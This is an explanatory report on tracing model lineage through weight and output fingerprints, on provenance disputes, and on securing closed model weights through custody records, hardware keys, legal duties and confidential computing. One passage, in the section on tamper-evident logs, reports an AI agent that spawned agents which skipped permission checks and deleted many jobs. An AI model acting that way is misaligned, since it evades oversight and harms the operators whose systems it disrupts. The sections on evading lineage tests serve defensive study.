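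Most weight comparisons ignore what a model has learned. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, tried to use both. Their method builds a third model, intended to represent what changed during fine-tuning:

third model = parent's initial weights + parent's weights − child's weights

The initial weights are the ones the parent had before its own training. If a weight began at 0.10, reached 0.50 in the parent and is 0.45 in the child, its value in the third model is 0.10 + (0.50 − 0.45) = 0.15. The idea is that the parent's knowledge should equal the knowledge that remains in the child plus what fine-tuning changed.

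To check this, Shang and colleagues give all three models the same inputs. A small neural network converts each model's responses into a list of numbers, then combines the lists for the child and the third model. If the combination is close enough to the parent's list, the method reports a relationship. The researchers trained this network on pairs whose relationship they knew.

They tested it on more than 500 image classifiers of one type, and on smaller collections of other models, including 27 from the Llama 3.1-8B family and 51 from the Qwen2.5-1.5B family:

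| Models | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 99–100% | 0–2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (image generator) | 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B family | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B family | 99% | 1% |

An earlier method that uses only weights, Neural Phylogeny, wrongly flagged 33% of the unrelated Llama pairs and 21% of the Qwen ones.

Shang and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it adds less than these results do. They describe the match between the lists as a necessary condition for descent, which can rule out a parent but can't confirm one. In the proof, they argue that an unrelated model could never pass, but they largely assume this instead of deriving it.

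The method also requires the parent's owner to supply the initial weights, and the two models must have the same shape for the subtraction to work. Shang and colleagues didn't have the initial weights of Llama 3.1-8B, so they used the finished model in their place and treated its fine-tunes as the parents. Their Llama experiments therefore tested whether the method could tell which fine-tune a later model came from, and they provide little evidence about whether it could prove descent from Llama itself.

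### Using outputs alone

Ha, Ding and colleagues, in *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, need only the pictures an image model produces. They give the suspect model and a pool of base models the same detailed prompts, and use standard software to turn each picture into a list of visual features. They then compare the distribution of the suspect model's features with that of each base model.

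Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL is a standard measure of how badly M approximates the other distribution. The result is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that never overlap. If half of one model's pictures and 90% of another's were of people, the divergence on that single feature would be about 0.15.

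A hypothesis test then checks whether the suspect is closer to some base model than separately trained models normally are. If it isn't, the model is treated as trained from scratch. Ha and colleagues evaluated the system on seven widely used diffusion models and many fine-tunes. They report high accuracy, even after the pictures have been edited or the weights slightly altered. The published materials, *Artifacts for* (2025), include 3,000 pictures per model.

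The result depends on which candidate parents are in the pool. If the true parent isn't there, the test can at best report no parent, and it may instead pick a relative of the true parent. A model can also partly match two families. *CSF* (2026), a similar test for image models, gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a score of 0.857 for the correct family and 0.143 for every other. In the same comparison, version 1.2 scored 0.571 for the correct family and 0.429 for a different one, SDXL.

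Comparing outputs seems to work less well for language models. Zhu and colleagues measured the same divergence between their Llama models' next-token probabilities, but it did not distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones. CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed from it more than two independent models did.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

Chang and colleagues, of Cisco and a company called VAIL, provide the best comparison of weight and behaviour fingerprints on the same model family. They used NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose starting weights NVIDIA has documented, so they could check their results against known answers. Cisco and VAIL both sell products in this area and benefit if fingerprints look useful, although they are frank about the limits.

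The weight comparison used Cisco's kit and a catalogue of 184 models. The behavioural comparison used a catalogue of 1,159 models and VAIL's method, which runs each model on fixed text and summarises the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Ordinary customers of a closed service rarely see those scores in full, so the method needs more access than a chat window provides.

For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues counted how many of its nearest neighbours were Qwen models, using the nearest 15 for weights and the nearest 100 for behaviour:

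| Documented starting weights | Qwen share by behaviour (range) | Qwen share by weights (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% (0–54%) | 20.9% (7–33%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 20.4% (1–38%) | 11.9% (7–33%) |
| Meta's Llama | 3.9% (0–18%) | 0.0% (0%) |
| Share of Qwen in the whole catalogue | 14.9% | 12.0% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. To test the null hypothesis that a model's starting weights are unrelated to its Qwen share, Chang and colleagues shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times. None of the shuffles produced as strong an ordering for weights, and only one did for behaviour. But several of the models are versions of one another, so the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest.

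Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, served as a comparison. Google's had exactly as many Qwen models among their behavioural neighbours as expected by chance, and Meta's had far fewer.

The groups overlap a lot, which the averages don't show. One Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours by behaviour. By weights, both the Qwen-based models and the ones NVIDIA trained from scratch had between one and five Qwen models among their 15 nearest neighbours. This count is therefore not enough to classify an individual model. This is probably partly because Qwen-based Nemotron models resemble one another, so they take up places in each other's lists of neighbours but count as NVIDIA models. A direct score for each pair of models would be more informative, but the study gives little idea of how accurate such scores would be.

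### Searching two million models

A test with a low false-positive rate can still flag many false parents when it is used to search a large number of models. Suppose a test wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated pairs, and someone uses it to search two million models for the parent of B. It will flag about 2,000 unrelated models. If it also flags the true parent, each flagged model has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being that parent.

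The same test is excellent for checking a single suspicion. If investigators already think there is an even chance that B came from A, and the test catches 99% of true pairs, a positive result raises the probability to 99.9%. The expected number of false alarms depends on how many candidates they try:

| Unrelated candidates | At a 2% false-positive rate | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
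| 150 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2 million | 40,000 | 2,000 |

A rate of 2%, as in some of Shang and colleagues' tests, is therefore acceptable in a dispute between two companies but far too high for searching Hugging Face. Cisco's database of 150 base models keeps the search manageable, but it can only return the nearest well-known ancestor. If B's parent is an obscure fine-tune of A, the search will return A at best.

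The independence test largely avoids this problem because users can set the threshold as low as they like. At a p-value threshold of 10^-12, a search of two million unrelated models would produce 0.000002 false alarms on average. The search would still return too many models, because A may have thousands of published descendants that are all related to B, and only one model on the list is B's parent.

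### Why direction is harder than relatedness

Cosine similarity and distance are the same in whichever order two models are compared, so neither measure by itself can show which model is the parent. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent.

Comparing three models helps less than one might expect. Suppose models X and Y are at distance 1 from each other, Y and Z are also at distance 1, and X and Z are at distance 1.41. If every round of fine-tuning moves the weights the same distance in an unrelated direction, at least three histories fit:

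- Y is the parent of both X and Z
- X is the parent of Y, which is the parent of Z
- Z is the parent of Y, which is the parent of X

The weights show that Y is in the middle, but not which model came first. Researchers can easily assume a direction without noticing. *CSF* groups Stable Diffusion 1.2 with the models derived from version 1.5, although 1.5's developers started from 1.2.

Some operations destroy information, and this can help show which of two models came from the other. If rounding model B's weights gives exactly model C's, then C is almost certainly the copy, because many different models would round to C and nobody could recover B from it. A model that contains a subset of another's layers is also much more likely to be the pruned version than the original.

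Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't destroy anything so obvious. Shang and colleagues make some progress because their scores fall with each generation. In one family of image classifiers, typical scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. A true parent should therefore score higher than a grandparent falsely presented as the parent. For Llama models, a true pair had a 97.7% chance of outscoring a false one, but that test used siblings in place of grandparents.

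Dates are often the best evidence. If the lab published A a year before B existed, A can't be B's child. Dates are weaker evidence when two companies release related models within weeks of each other, because either could have had its model privately for months, and both could have started from a third model that nobody published. It would help if one of them had entered a digest of its model in a public log.

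### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. On 4 July an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper alleging an "extraordinary correlation" between that model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The paper's main figure was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters, zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. The paper's author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

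Huawei's research lab denied the allegation the next day. It said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, and that Pangu was the first model of its size trained entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using other open-source code, which it said was in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives.

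Neither side's evidence is strong. A correlation of 0.927 means little without knowing how often unrelated models reach it. It also compares how the parameters are distributed, not the individual weights, and similar designs and training methods could produce similar distributions. Huawei's use of Ascend chips doesn't show what weights it started from. The version of Zhu and colleagues' test that handles different architectures would give much better evidence than either, and anyone with both sets of weights could run it. The dispute seems to have faded without an independent finding.

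### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

The South Korean dispute had a clearer outcome. Upstage, a start-up, had built Solar Open 100B for a government-funded project that required teams to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, who runs another Korean AI company, alleged that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he had found a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalisation-layer (LayerNorm) parameters.

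Upstage held a public verification session the next day and disclosed the model's training record. Its chief executive, Kim Seonghoon, called the similarity a statistical illusion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*.

The arithmetic supports him. Developers usually start these parameters at 1, and training tends to leave them positive. Take two unrelated lists of numbers that each average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Their cosine similarity will be about

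1² ÷ (1² + 0.18²) = 0.969

which is almost exactly the figure in the allegation. Subtracting the average from each list first would bring the similarity down to about 0. Ordinary weights average close to 0 already, so cosine similarity is much less misleading for them. Cisco's kit also uses the normalisation layers, and the Korean case is a good argument for never relying on that measurement alone.

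Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute ended within days with technical verification and a public apology, evidently from the accuser. Digital Today reports that Upstage did take parts of its code for running the model from an open-source Hugging Face project, and that it corrected the licence notice. A developer can reuse code of this kind and still train the weights from scratch.

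### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi

Cisco treats it as established that Composer 2 derives partly from Kimi 2.5, and cites no measurement. Cursor keeps Composer 2's weights private, unlike those in the other two cases, so outsiders couldn't have run the independence test or Cisco's own kit on them. If Cursor had denied the link, outsiders would have had to rely on the model's outputs, a leak or a court order.

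### Retraining, merging and disguise

A company that wants to hide a parent can keep training the model, change its structure or deliberately disguise the weights. The published tests give some idea of how well each method holds up:

| Method | More training | Changed structure | Disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence test, exact version | Survived 750 billion tokens | Needs the same architecture | Fails if somebody reorders the neurons |
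| Independence test, robust version | Also found every related pair | Found pruned models | Survived reordering and the retraining of single layers |
| Model Provenance Kit | Found all ordinary fine-tunes | Missed four extreme cases | Not part of the reported results |
| Fine-tuning trajectory | Found 97–100% across generations | Found 36–76% after distillation | Small random changes had little effect |
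| Comparison of pictures | High accuracy on fine-tunes | Doesn't depend on structure | High accuracy after edits to pictures or weights |

The robust independence test did best, but Zhu and colleagues call their simulated opponent only "somewhat strong". They retrained one layer at a time, and nobody can list every change that would leave a model's outputs intact. A determined opponent who knew the test could probably evade it with a change they didn't try.

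Distillation is the most effective evasion here because the new model contains none of the old weights. Shang and colleagues distilled a copy of their own image classifier and then tried to identify it as a copy. When the copy was 65% accurate, against 90% for the original, they detected it 76% of the time. They call this "almost perfect detection", which overstates the result. When the copy was 49% accurate, they detected it 36% of the time.

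They argue that a thief would not accept such a loss of quality. That may be true of this experiment, in which the copy was a tiny network made without access to the original training data. But the experiment is weak evidence about large language models, because a thief with plenty of text might lose much less quality.

Pruning is less of a worry. Removing 10% of the weights before fine-tuning barely affected Shang and colleagues' results. Heavier pruning made language and image models much harder to trace, but removing half the weights also made the models considerably worse. An opponent who knew the test questions could train a language model to answer them differently, so investigators should keep the questions secret or write new ones for each case.

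Merging has received less attention. Shang and colleagues included merged models in their Qwen collection but did not report separate results for them. A merge of two fine-tunes of A should still test as related to A, so merging would hide the specific fine-tunes better than it would hide the model family.

### A lead, a contract claim or proof

A match in behaviour, or a moderately high score from a tool like Cisco's, is a lead that can justify asking the publisher questions or running a better test. Chang and colleagues take this view too, and under Cisco's rules on evidence a similarity score can't establish a link by itself. A company that publishes an accusation based only on a lead may have to apologise.

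Similarity scores are more useful in a contract, because the parties can agree in advance what a result means. A buyer could require the supplier to name every parent model and to open its training records if the model fails a specified test at a specified threshold. The buyer would then have to prove only that the model failed the test, not what happened during training. The test still needs a low false-positive rate, and the supplier needs a chance to explain a result caused by a permitted ancestor.

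An exact p-value of 10^-308 is close to proof, but only that the two models did not start from independent random weights. Cisco's rules seem too cautious if they would label such a pair "independent" because there is no document. But the p-value is not the probability that the accused company is innocent. The accuser might have copied the accused, both might have used the same public model, or the licence might have allowed what happened.

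To prove that B came from A without permission, the lab would need the test result, evidence that A existed first, and evidence that rules out a common ancestor. The company's training records would usually settle the matter, as Upstage's did, if investigators can confirm that the records are genuine. For a model with closed weights, Shang and colleagues suggest first comparing the models' behaviour and then, if the comparison raises suspicion, seeking the weights through legal channels. A court-appointed expert could run the weight test in private and report the result without giving either side the other's files.

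## Keeping custody of closed weights inside a developer

A lab that keeps model Z closed can refuse to hand over the model's files for comparison, but this protects Z only while nobody else has a copy. The lab therefore has to know where Z's weights are, who can read them and what those people do with them.

### Custody, ownership, possession and control

Custody of model weights means being able to use or copy them and being responsible for them. It differs from ownership, possession and control. Ownership is a legal right, which the lab keeps wherever the files go. Possession means holding the files, even if the holder can't read them. Control is the power to decide who may use the weights and to stop that use.

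A cloud host that stores an encrypted copy of Z without the key could duplicate or lose the files, but it can't use the model. An engineer at the lab who can read the weights doesn't own them, but she could steal a working model.

| Party | Owns Z | Possesses files | Controls use | Has custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Host with encrypted files and no key | no | yes | no | no |
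| Engineer who can read the weights | no | while she works on them | no | yes |
| Manager who approves access | no | no | partly | no |
| Customer of the service | no | no | no | no |
| Thief with a readable copy | no | yes | of that copy | has the ability, but not the responsibility |

The host would gain the ability to use Z if somebody leaked the key, so the lab should keep track of encrypted copies too. A host that runs Z, instead of just storing it, normally has the decrypted weights in its machines' memory. This is a common arrangement. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists its main Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. (Special hardware can limit what such a host sees, and the lab can withhold the key until the hardware proves what software it is running.)

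People can also misuse a model without having custody of it. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password for sending requests to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors could use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it, which it couldn't have done if they had taken the weights.

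### Why a complete log can't rule out a copy

Police keep a chain of custody for physical evidence. An officer seals a knife in a numbered bag, and everyone who takes the bag signs for it. If the record has no gaps and the seal is intact, a court can infer that this is the same knife and that nobody else had it in the meantime. The second inference works because a knife can be in only one place at a time.

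Weights don't have that property. If the engineer copies Z to a private drive during an approved session, the original stays where it was with the same digest. The log correctly shows that she opened the file, and its later entries will also be correct. A complete log and a matching digest are good evidence that nobody has altered the lab's copy, but they can't rule out the existence of another copy.

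The comparison with police evidence is still useful for investigating a leak. If a copy of Z appears online, the lab can start with the people who had access to that checkpoint. If the lab gave each outside recipient slightly different weights, those differences can also narrow the search, unless the thief removed them.

### A custody record for model Z

A good record would let the lab answer questions about any copy it knows of. For Z, with invented entries and shortened digests, it might look like this:

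```
checkpoint   Z, 2 TB, digest e47b...

copies       1  encrypted, lab storage, file digest 90cd...
             2  encrypted, cloud host, file digest 3b18...
             3  decrypted, memory of 40 servers, loaded from copy 2
             4  4-bit version, 0.5 TB, digest 77fa..., encrypted

keys         K1 opens copies 1 and 4; K2 opens copy 2
             both in hardware modules; administrators: P and Q

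access       14 Apr, 10:02-12:02: engineer R reads copy 4
             reason: speed test; approved by S

transfer     9 Mar: copy 2 sent to cloud host
             host confirms digest 3b18...

deletion     2 May: copy 5, at a closed test site
             key K3 destroyed; module's signed receipt 6ad0...
```

Encrypting the same file with a different key gives a different digest, so the record needs the digest of each encrypted file as well as that of Z. The quantized version also needs its own entry, since it would probably be just as useful to a thief. Checkpoints saved late in training need entries for the same reason, and people can easily forget them once the final model is ready.

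Deletion is hard to prove. The usual way to delete encrypted files is to destroy the key, which makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including forgotten backups. A hardware module can sign a receipt for the key's destruction, but the receipt doesn't rule out that someone had already exported the key, or decrypted the file and kept the result. A host's signed statement that it wiped its disks is even weaker evidence, since it is only a claim.

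### Approval by two people

With two-person approval, an engineer asks for access to a particular copy of the weights, gives a reason and says how long she needs. A second employee approves or refuses. If he approves, the system gives her a temporary credential and records both names. A thief who steals one employee's login can't get the weights with that login alone.

An administrator who can edit the approval software may be able to bypass the rule, and a colleague who handles fifty approval requests a day may stop reading them. A lab can make the rule harder to bypass by splitting the decryption key into two shares. Real keys typically have 256 bits, but a four-bit key shows the method. If the key is 1011 and the first share is the random string 0110, the second share is the key with its bits flipped wherever the first share has a 1, which gives 1101. Either share alone leaves all sixteen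 possible keys equally likely, but combining the two in the same way restores the key.

### Keys held in hardware

A hardware security module can protect the key that decrypts Z, just as it can protect a signing key. The lab encrypts Z with an ordinary key and has the module encrypt only that key, so the module doesn't have to process terabytes of data. To load Z, a server sends the encrypted key to the module, which checks the approvals and returns the ordinary key.

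Encryption protects stored copies very well, but once the server has decrypted the weights, anyone who can read its memory can copy them. So the lab also has to restrict who can log in to the server and what software it runs.

### Limits on outgoing data

Z is 2 TB, while the answers it produces are tiny. If the service writes a million tokens per second at about four bytes each, it sends 32 megabits of text per second, so the lab could cap outgoing traffic at 40 megabits per second. A thief who used all of the spare 8 megabits per second would need about 23 days to send Z, or almost six days for the 4-bit version, and the monitoring staff could notice that the connection was always full.

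Real services send more than plain text, so the cap would have to be looser. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

### Tamper-evident logs

An insider who steals weights may try to delete the evidence. To make that visible, the lab can include in each log entry's hash the hash of the entry before it:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
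h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

Changing entry 1 changes all three hashes. An administrator could hide the change by recomputing the whole chain, so the lab should regularly send the latest hash to someone the administrator can't influence, such as an outside auditor. If the administrator then rewrites the log, the auditor's hash won't match the one in the log.

Hashing can't recover events that nobody logged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, describes a case in which an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and people found out because one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because there was no record.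 If the agent had copied a file instead, nobody might have noticed.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's February report lists ten controls on weights. They include two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, central logging, hardware keys for logging in, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and a rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices. The controls also block staff from saving weights to outside cloud storage. They reject sensitive requests from unapproved networks, so a stolen credential is less useful on the thief's own computer.

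The list is unusually specific, but outsiders can't judge how well the controls work. According to ai.rud.is, the August report repeats the ten controls but redacts caveats on six without identifying which six. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for the redactions, since the caveats would help attackers.

Anthropic's plans suggest that its record-keeping is incomplete. It aims, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, to have central records of all critical AI development activities by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It has also built prototypes of isolated environments to measure how much they would slow its work. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to deploy some systems for running models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had postponed the matching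 physical security.

### Leaks and insiders

The best-known leaks began with outsiders who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files.

Miqu, a model related to Llama 2, appeared online in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. Better controls on Mistral's own staff wouldn't have prevented the leak, but a watermark can help a developer identify the source.

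Two incidents happened inside developers in autumn 2026, and neither company found that anyone had taken weights. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a conference room. The FBI later arrested an engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. This is a weaker statement than a finding that he did neither, and the investigation was still open.

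A recorder could do damage without touching the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the research institute RAND, points out that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a brief conversation. RAND counts 44 ways to steal such knowledge. An inventory of digests doesn't help here because the secret isn't a particular file.

The second incident was at Anthropic. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, describes how researchers at the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into the company's business systems through third-party software. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists pay details, meeting notes and Slack messages among the exposed data. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that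 it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's bug-bounty rules, which Cathedral disputed.

This is modest evidence that Anthropic separates its business systems from its weights. It isn't a test of the barrier between them, because the published accounts don't show that Cathedral tried to cross it.

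### RAND's five security levels

Most public discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024. They asked what a developer would need in order to stop attackers of different strengths:

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, days, up to $1,000 |
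| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of them | A thousand experts, years, up to $1 billion |

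According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report also identifies 38 kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. (Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report.) A level is therefore a judgement about the likely outcome of an attack, so a developer can't reach it just by completing a checklist. The RAND team recommended measures for each level but called them preliminary.

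SL5 is still largely a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write its requirements for AI data centres. When Anthropic announced the third version of its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that protection this strong is not currently possible and would need help from national security agencies.

### What developers say about their own level

Anthropic uses its own scale and protects its strongest models at a standard called ASL-3, which is meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. The standard does not cover state attackers with novel methods, so it falls short of SL4.

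"Sophisticated insiders" are also out of scope. In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't require any particular skill, and it includes the employees who could most easily take a copy. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so Anthropic would have trouble claiming even that level in full.

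According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says in its August report that no frontier developer, including itself, can stop state attackers. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder as it adds data centres, as attackers get better AI, and as its own limits on misuse and distillation make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels based on what a model can do, but Google does not say which level it has reached. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the framework recommends "Security level 2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate a research team. Google adopts RAND's goals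 for each level but not its list of measures, and says its actual security may often exceed the recommendations.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a level on RAND's scale. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how its practices fit new legal requirements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with a safety policy. Such a policy is evidence of what a company intends, but it does not show how well the company's security would hold up against an attacker.

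Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or dramatically speed up AI research. For models that can speed up research this much, it also recommends controls on insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because it thinks that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Google likewise says that strong security has limited social value unless all frontier developers adopt it. It allows itself to treat a lower level as adequate if that level matches the security of similarly capable models elsewhere.

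The argument is reasonable when several companies have equally good models, since a thief can target the one with the weakest security. It is much less convincing for a company whose model is clearly ahead, because a thief couldn't get an equivalent model elsewhere. If companies only match their competitors' security, it could also stay low at all of them.

Outside assessments are mostly reviews of documents. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the 2+ standard but criticises the reliance on internal judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it "no good" that Anthropic still leaves state attackers out of scope. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says labs' real security levels aren't publicly stated anywhere and researchers sometimes still keep weights on laptops. No outside body seems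 to have tested a frontier developer against RAND's scale and published the result.

### Legal duties to secure weights

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify a RAND level. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show compliance, is more detailed. Signatories must say which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. The code's suggested measures include encrypting the weights and keeping a secure register of every device and location that stores them. This register is similar to the inventory in Z's custody record.

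The security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is sensible if the goal is to prevent misuse, since a thief could download the better model instead, but the owner might still care a great deal about the theft.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. Developers must follow what they publish or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security. OpenAI (2026) presents its governance framework as covering both this law and the EU code.

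Trade-secret law in the EU and the United States gives developers another reason to guard their weights, because a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to protect a secret may lose the right to sue over its theft.

The two regimes differ most in what they require after a theft. Signatories to the EU code report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days. California's SB 53 treats stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury, so a lab that found a stolen copy of Z running on a stranger's servers might not have to file an incident report until somebody was hurt. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a wider US framework that also counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident.

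## Letting closed weights run on other people's machines

The lab can enforce approval rules, logs and limits on outgoing data only where it controls the machines or trusts their operator. Some customers want model Z on their own hardware. A hospital may refuse to send patients' scans to anyone, and a government may insist that the model run inside its borders. If the lab hands over the files, the customer has custody of Z, and only a contract prohibits copying.

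Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) say that model owners usually choose between releasing open weights, which often leaves them with no control or income, and offering a service that puts users' privacy at risk. A third option is to send the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running software the lab has approved. The customer operates the machine but, in theory, can't read the weights inside it.

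### Trusted execution environments

An administrator can normally read decrypted weights in a computer's memory. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. According to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, the processor isolates the data inside the chip and uses a temporary key to encrypt whatever it writes to main memory, so an administrator who inspects that memory sees only ciphertext.

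Intel and AMD make the main versions for servers. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a real one. A virtual machine suits large models better because an ordinary serving program can run in it with few changes. These systems protect the secrecy of the data but don't guarantee that the program keeps running, so the customer can still switch the machine off.

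Large models run on GPUs, so the protection must cover them too. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has had a confidential mode since 2023, according to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk. The protected virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, which hides the weights from the host in transit. Z is too large for one GPU, so every GPU that holds part of it, and every link between them, would need protection.

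### Remote attestation

The lab also needs evidence that the customer is running the right software inside a trusted execution environment. Remote attestation provides this evidence in a report signed by the hardware.

As the protected machine starts, the system hashes each piece of software before running it and chains the hashes together, as in a tamper-evident log. In simplified form:

```
m1 = H(0,  firmware)
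m2 = H(m1, operating system)
m3 = H(m2, serving program)
```

The final value, m3, is called the measurement. The processor puts it in a report with a short value chosen by the software, and signs the report with a key that the operator isn't supposed to be able to extract. The chip maker certifies that the key belongs to a genuine processor. A remote party can check the certificate and the signature, and compare the measurement with a list of approved ones.

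A confidential GPU signs its own report, separate from the processor's. The verifier has to confirm that both reports come from the same deployment, because a customer could otherwise combine a genuine processor report with one from a GPU somewhere else. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), an Internet-Draft by an independent inventor, cites current proposals for attesting the two together.

An approved measurement identifies the software that started but doesn't show that the software is safe. Das also points out that systems usually check attestation when a session begins, so a good attestation report doesn't by itself authorise everything that leaves the machine later.

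### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a format for this kind of arrangement. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that WCM consists of a specification, a Python software kit and a test suite. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that existing products protect the customer from the model, while WCM "protects the model from the customer". The specification is open but has not reached version 1.0.

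Siddique describes the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest identifies the weights and contains the conditions for unlocking them. For Z, with an invented layout and shortened digests, it might say:

```
weights                 Z, e47b...
accepted measurements   5e1c... (serving program, version 7)
required evidence       processor and GPU
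signed by               the lab, as builder
                        the custodian
```

WCM uses "custodian" for the party that runs the key broker, the service that decides whether to release the decryption key. A launch then goes as follows:

1. The serving program starts in a trusted execution environment on the customer's machine and asks the broker for a challenge, which is a value that works only once.
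2. The program generates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs evidence that covers the challenge, the program's measurement and the new public key. If the policy requires a GPU, the program supplies evidence from that too.
3. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, whether the evidence is fresh, and whether the measurement is on the approved list.
4. If everything passes, the broker encrypts Z's decryption key with the program's public key. This is called sealing.
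5. The program opens the sealed key with its private key, decrypts Z and starts to answer requests.

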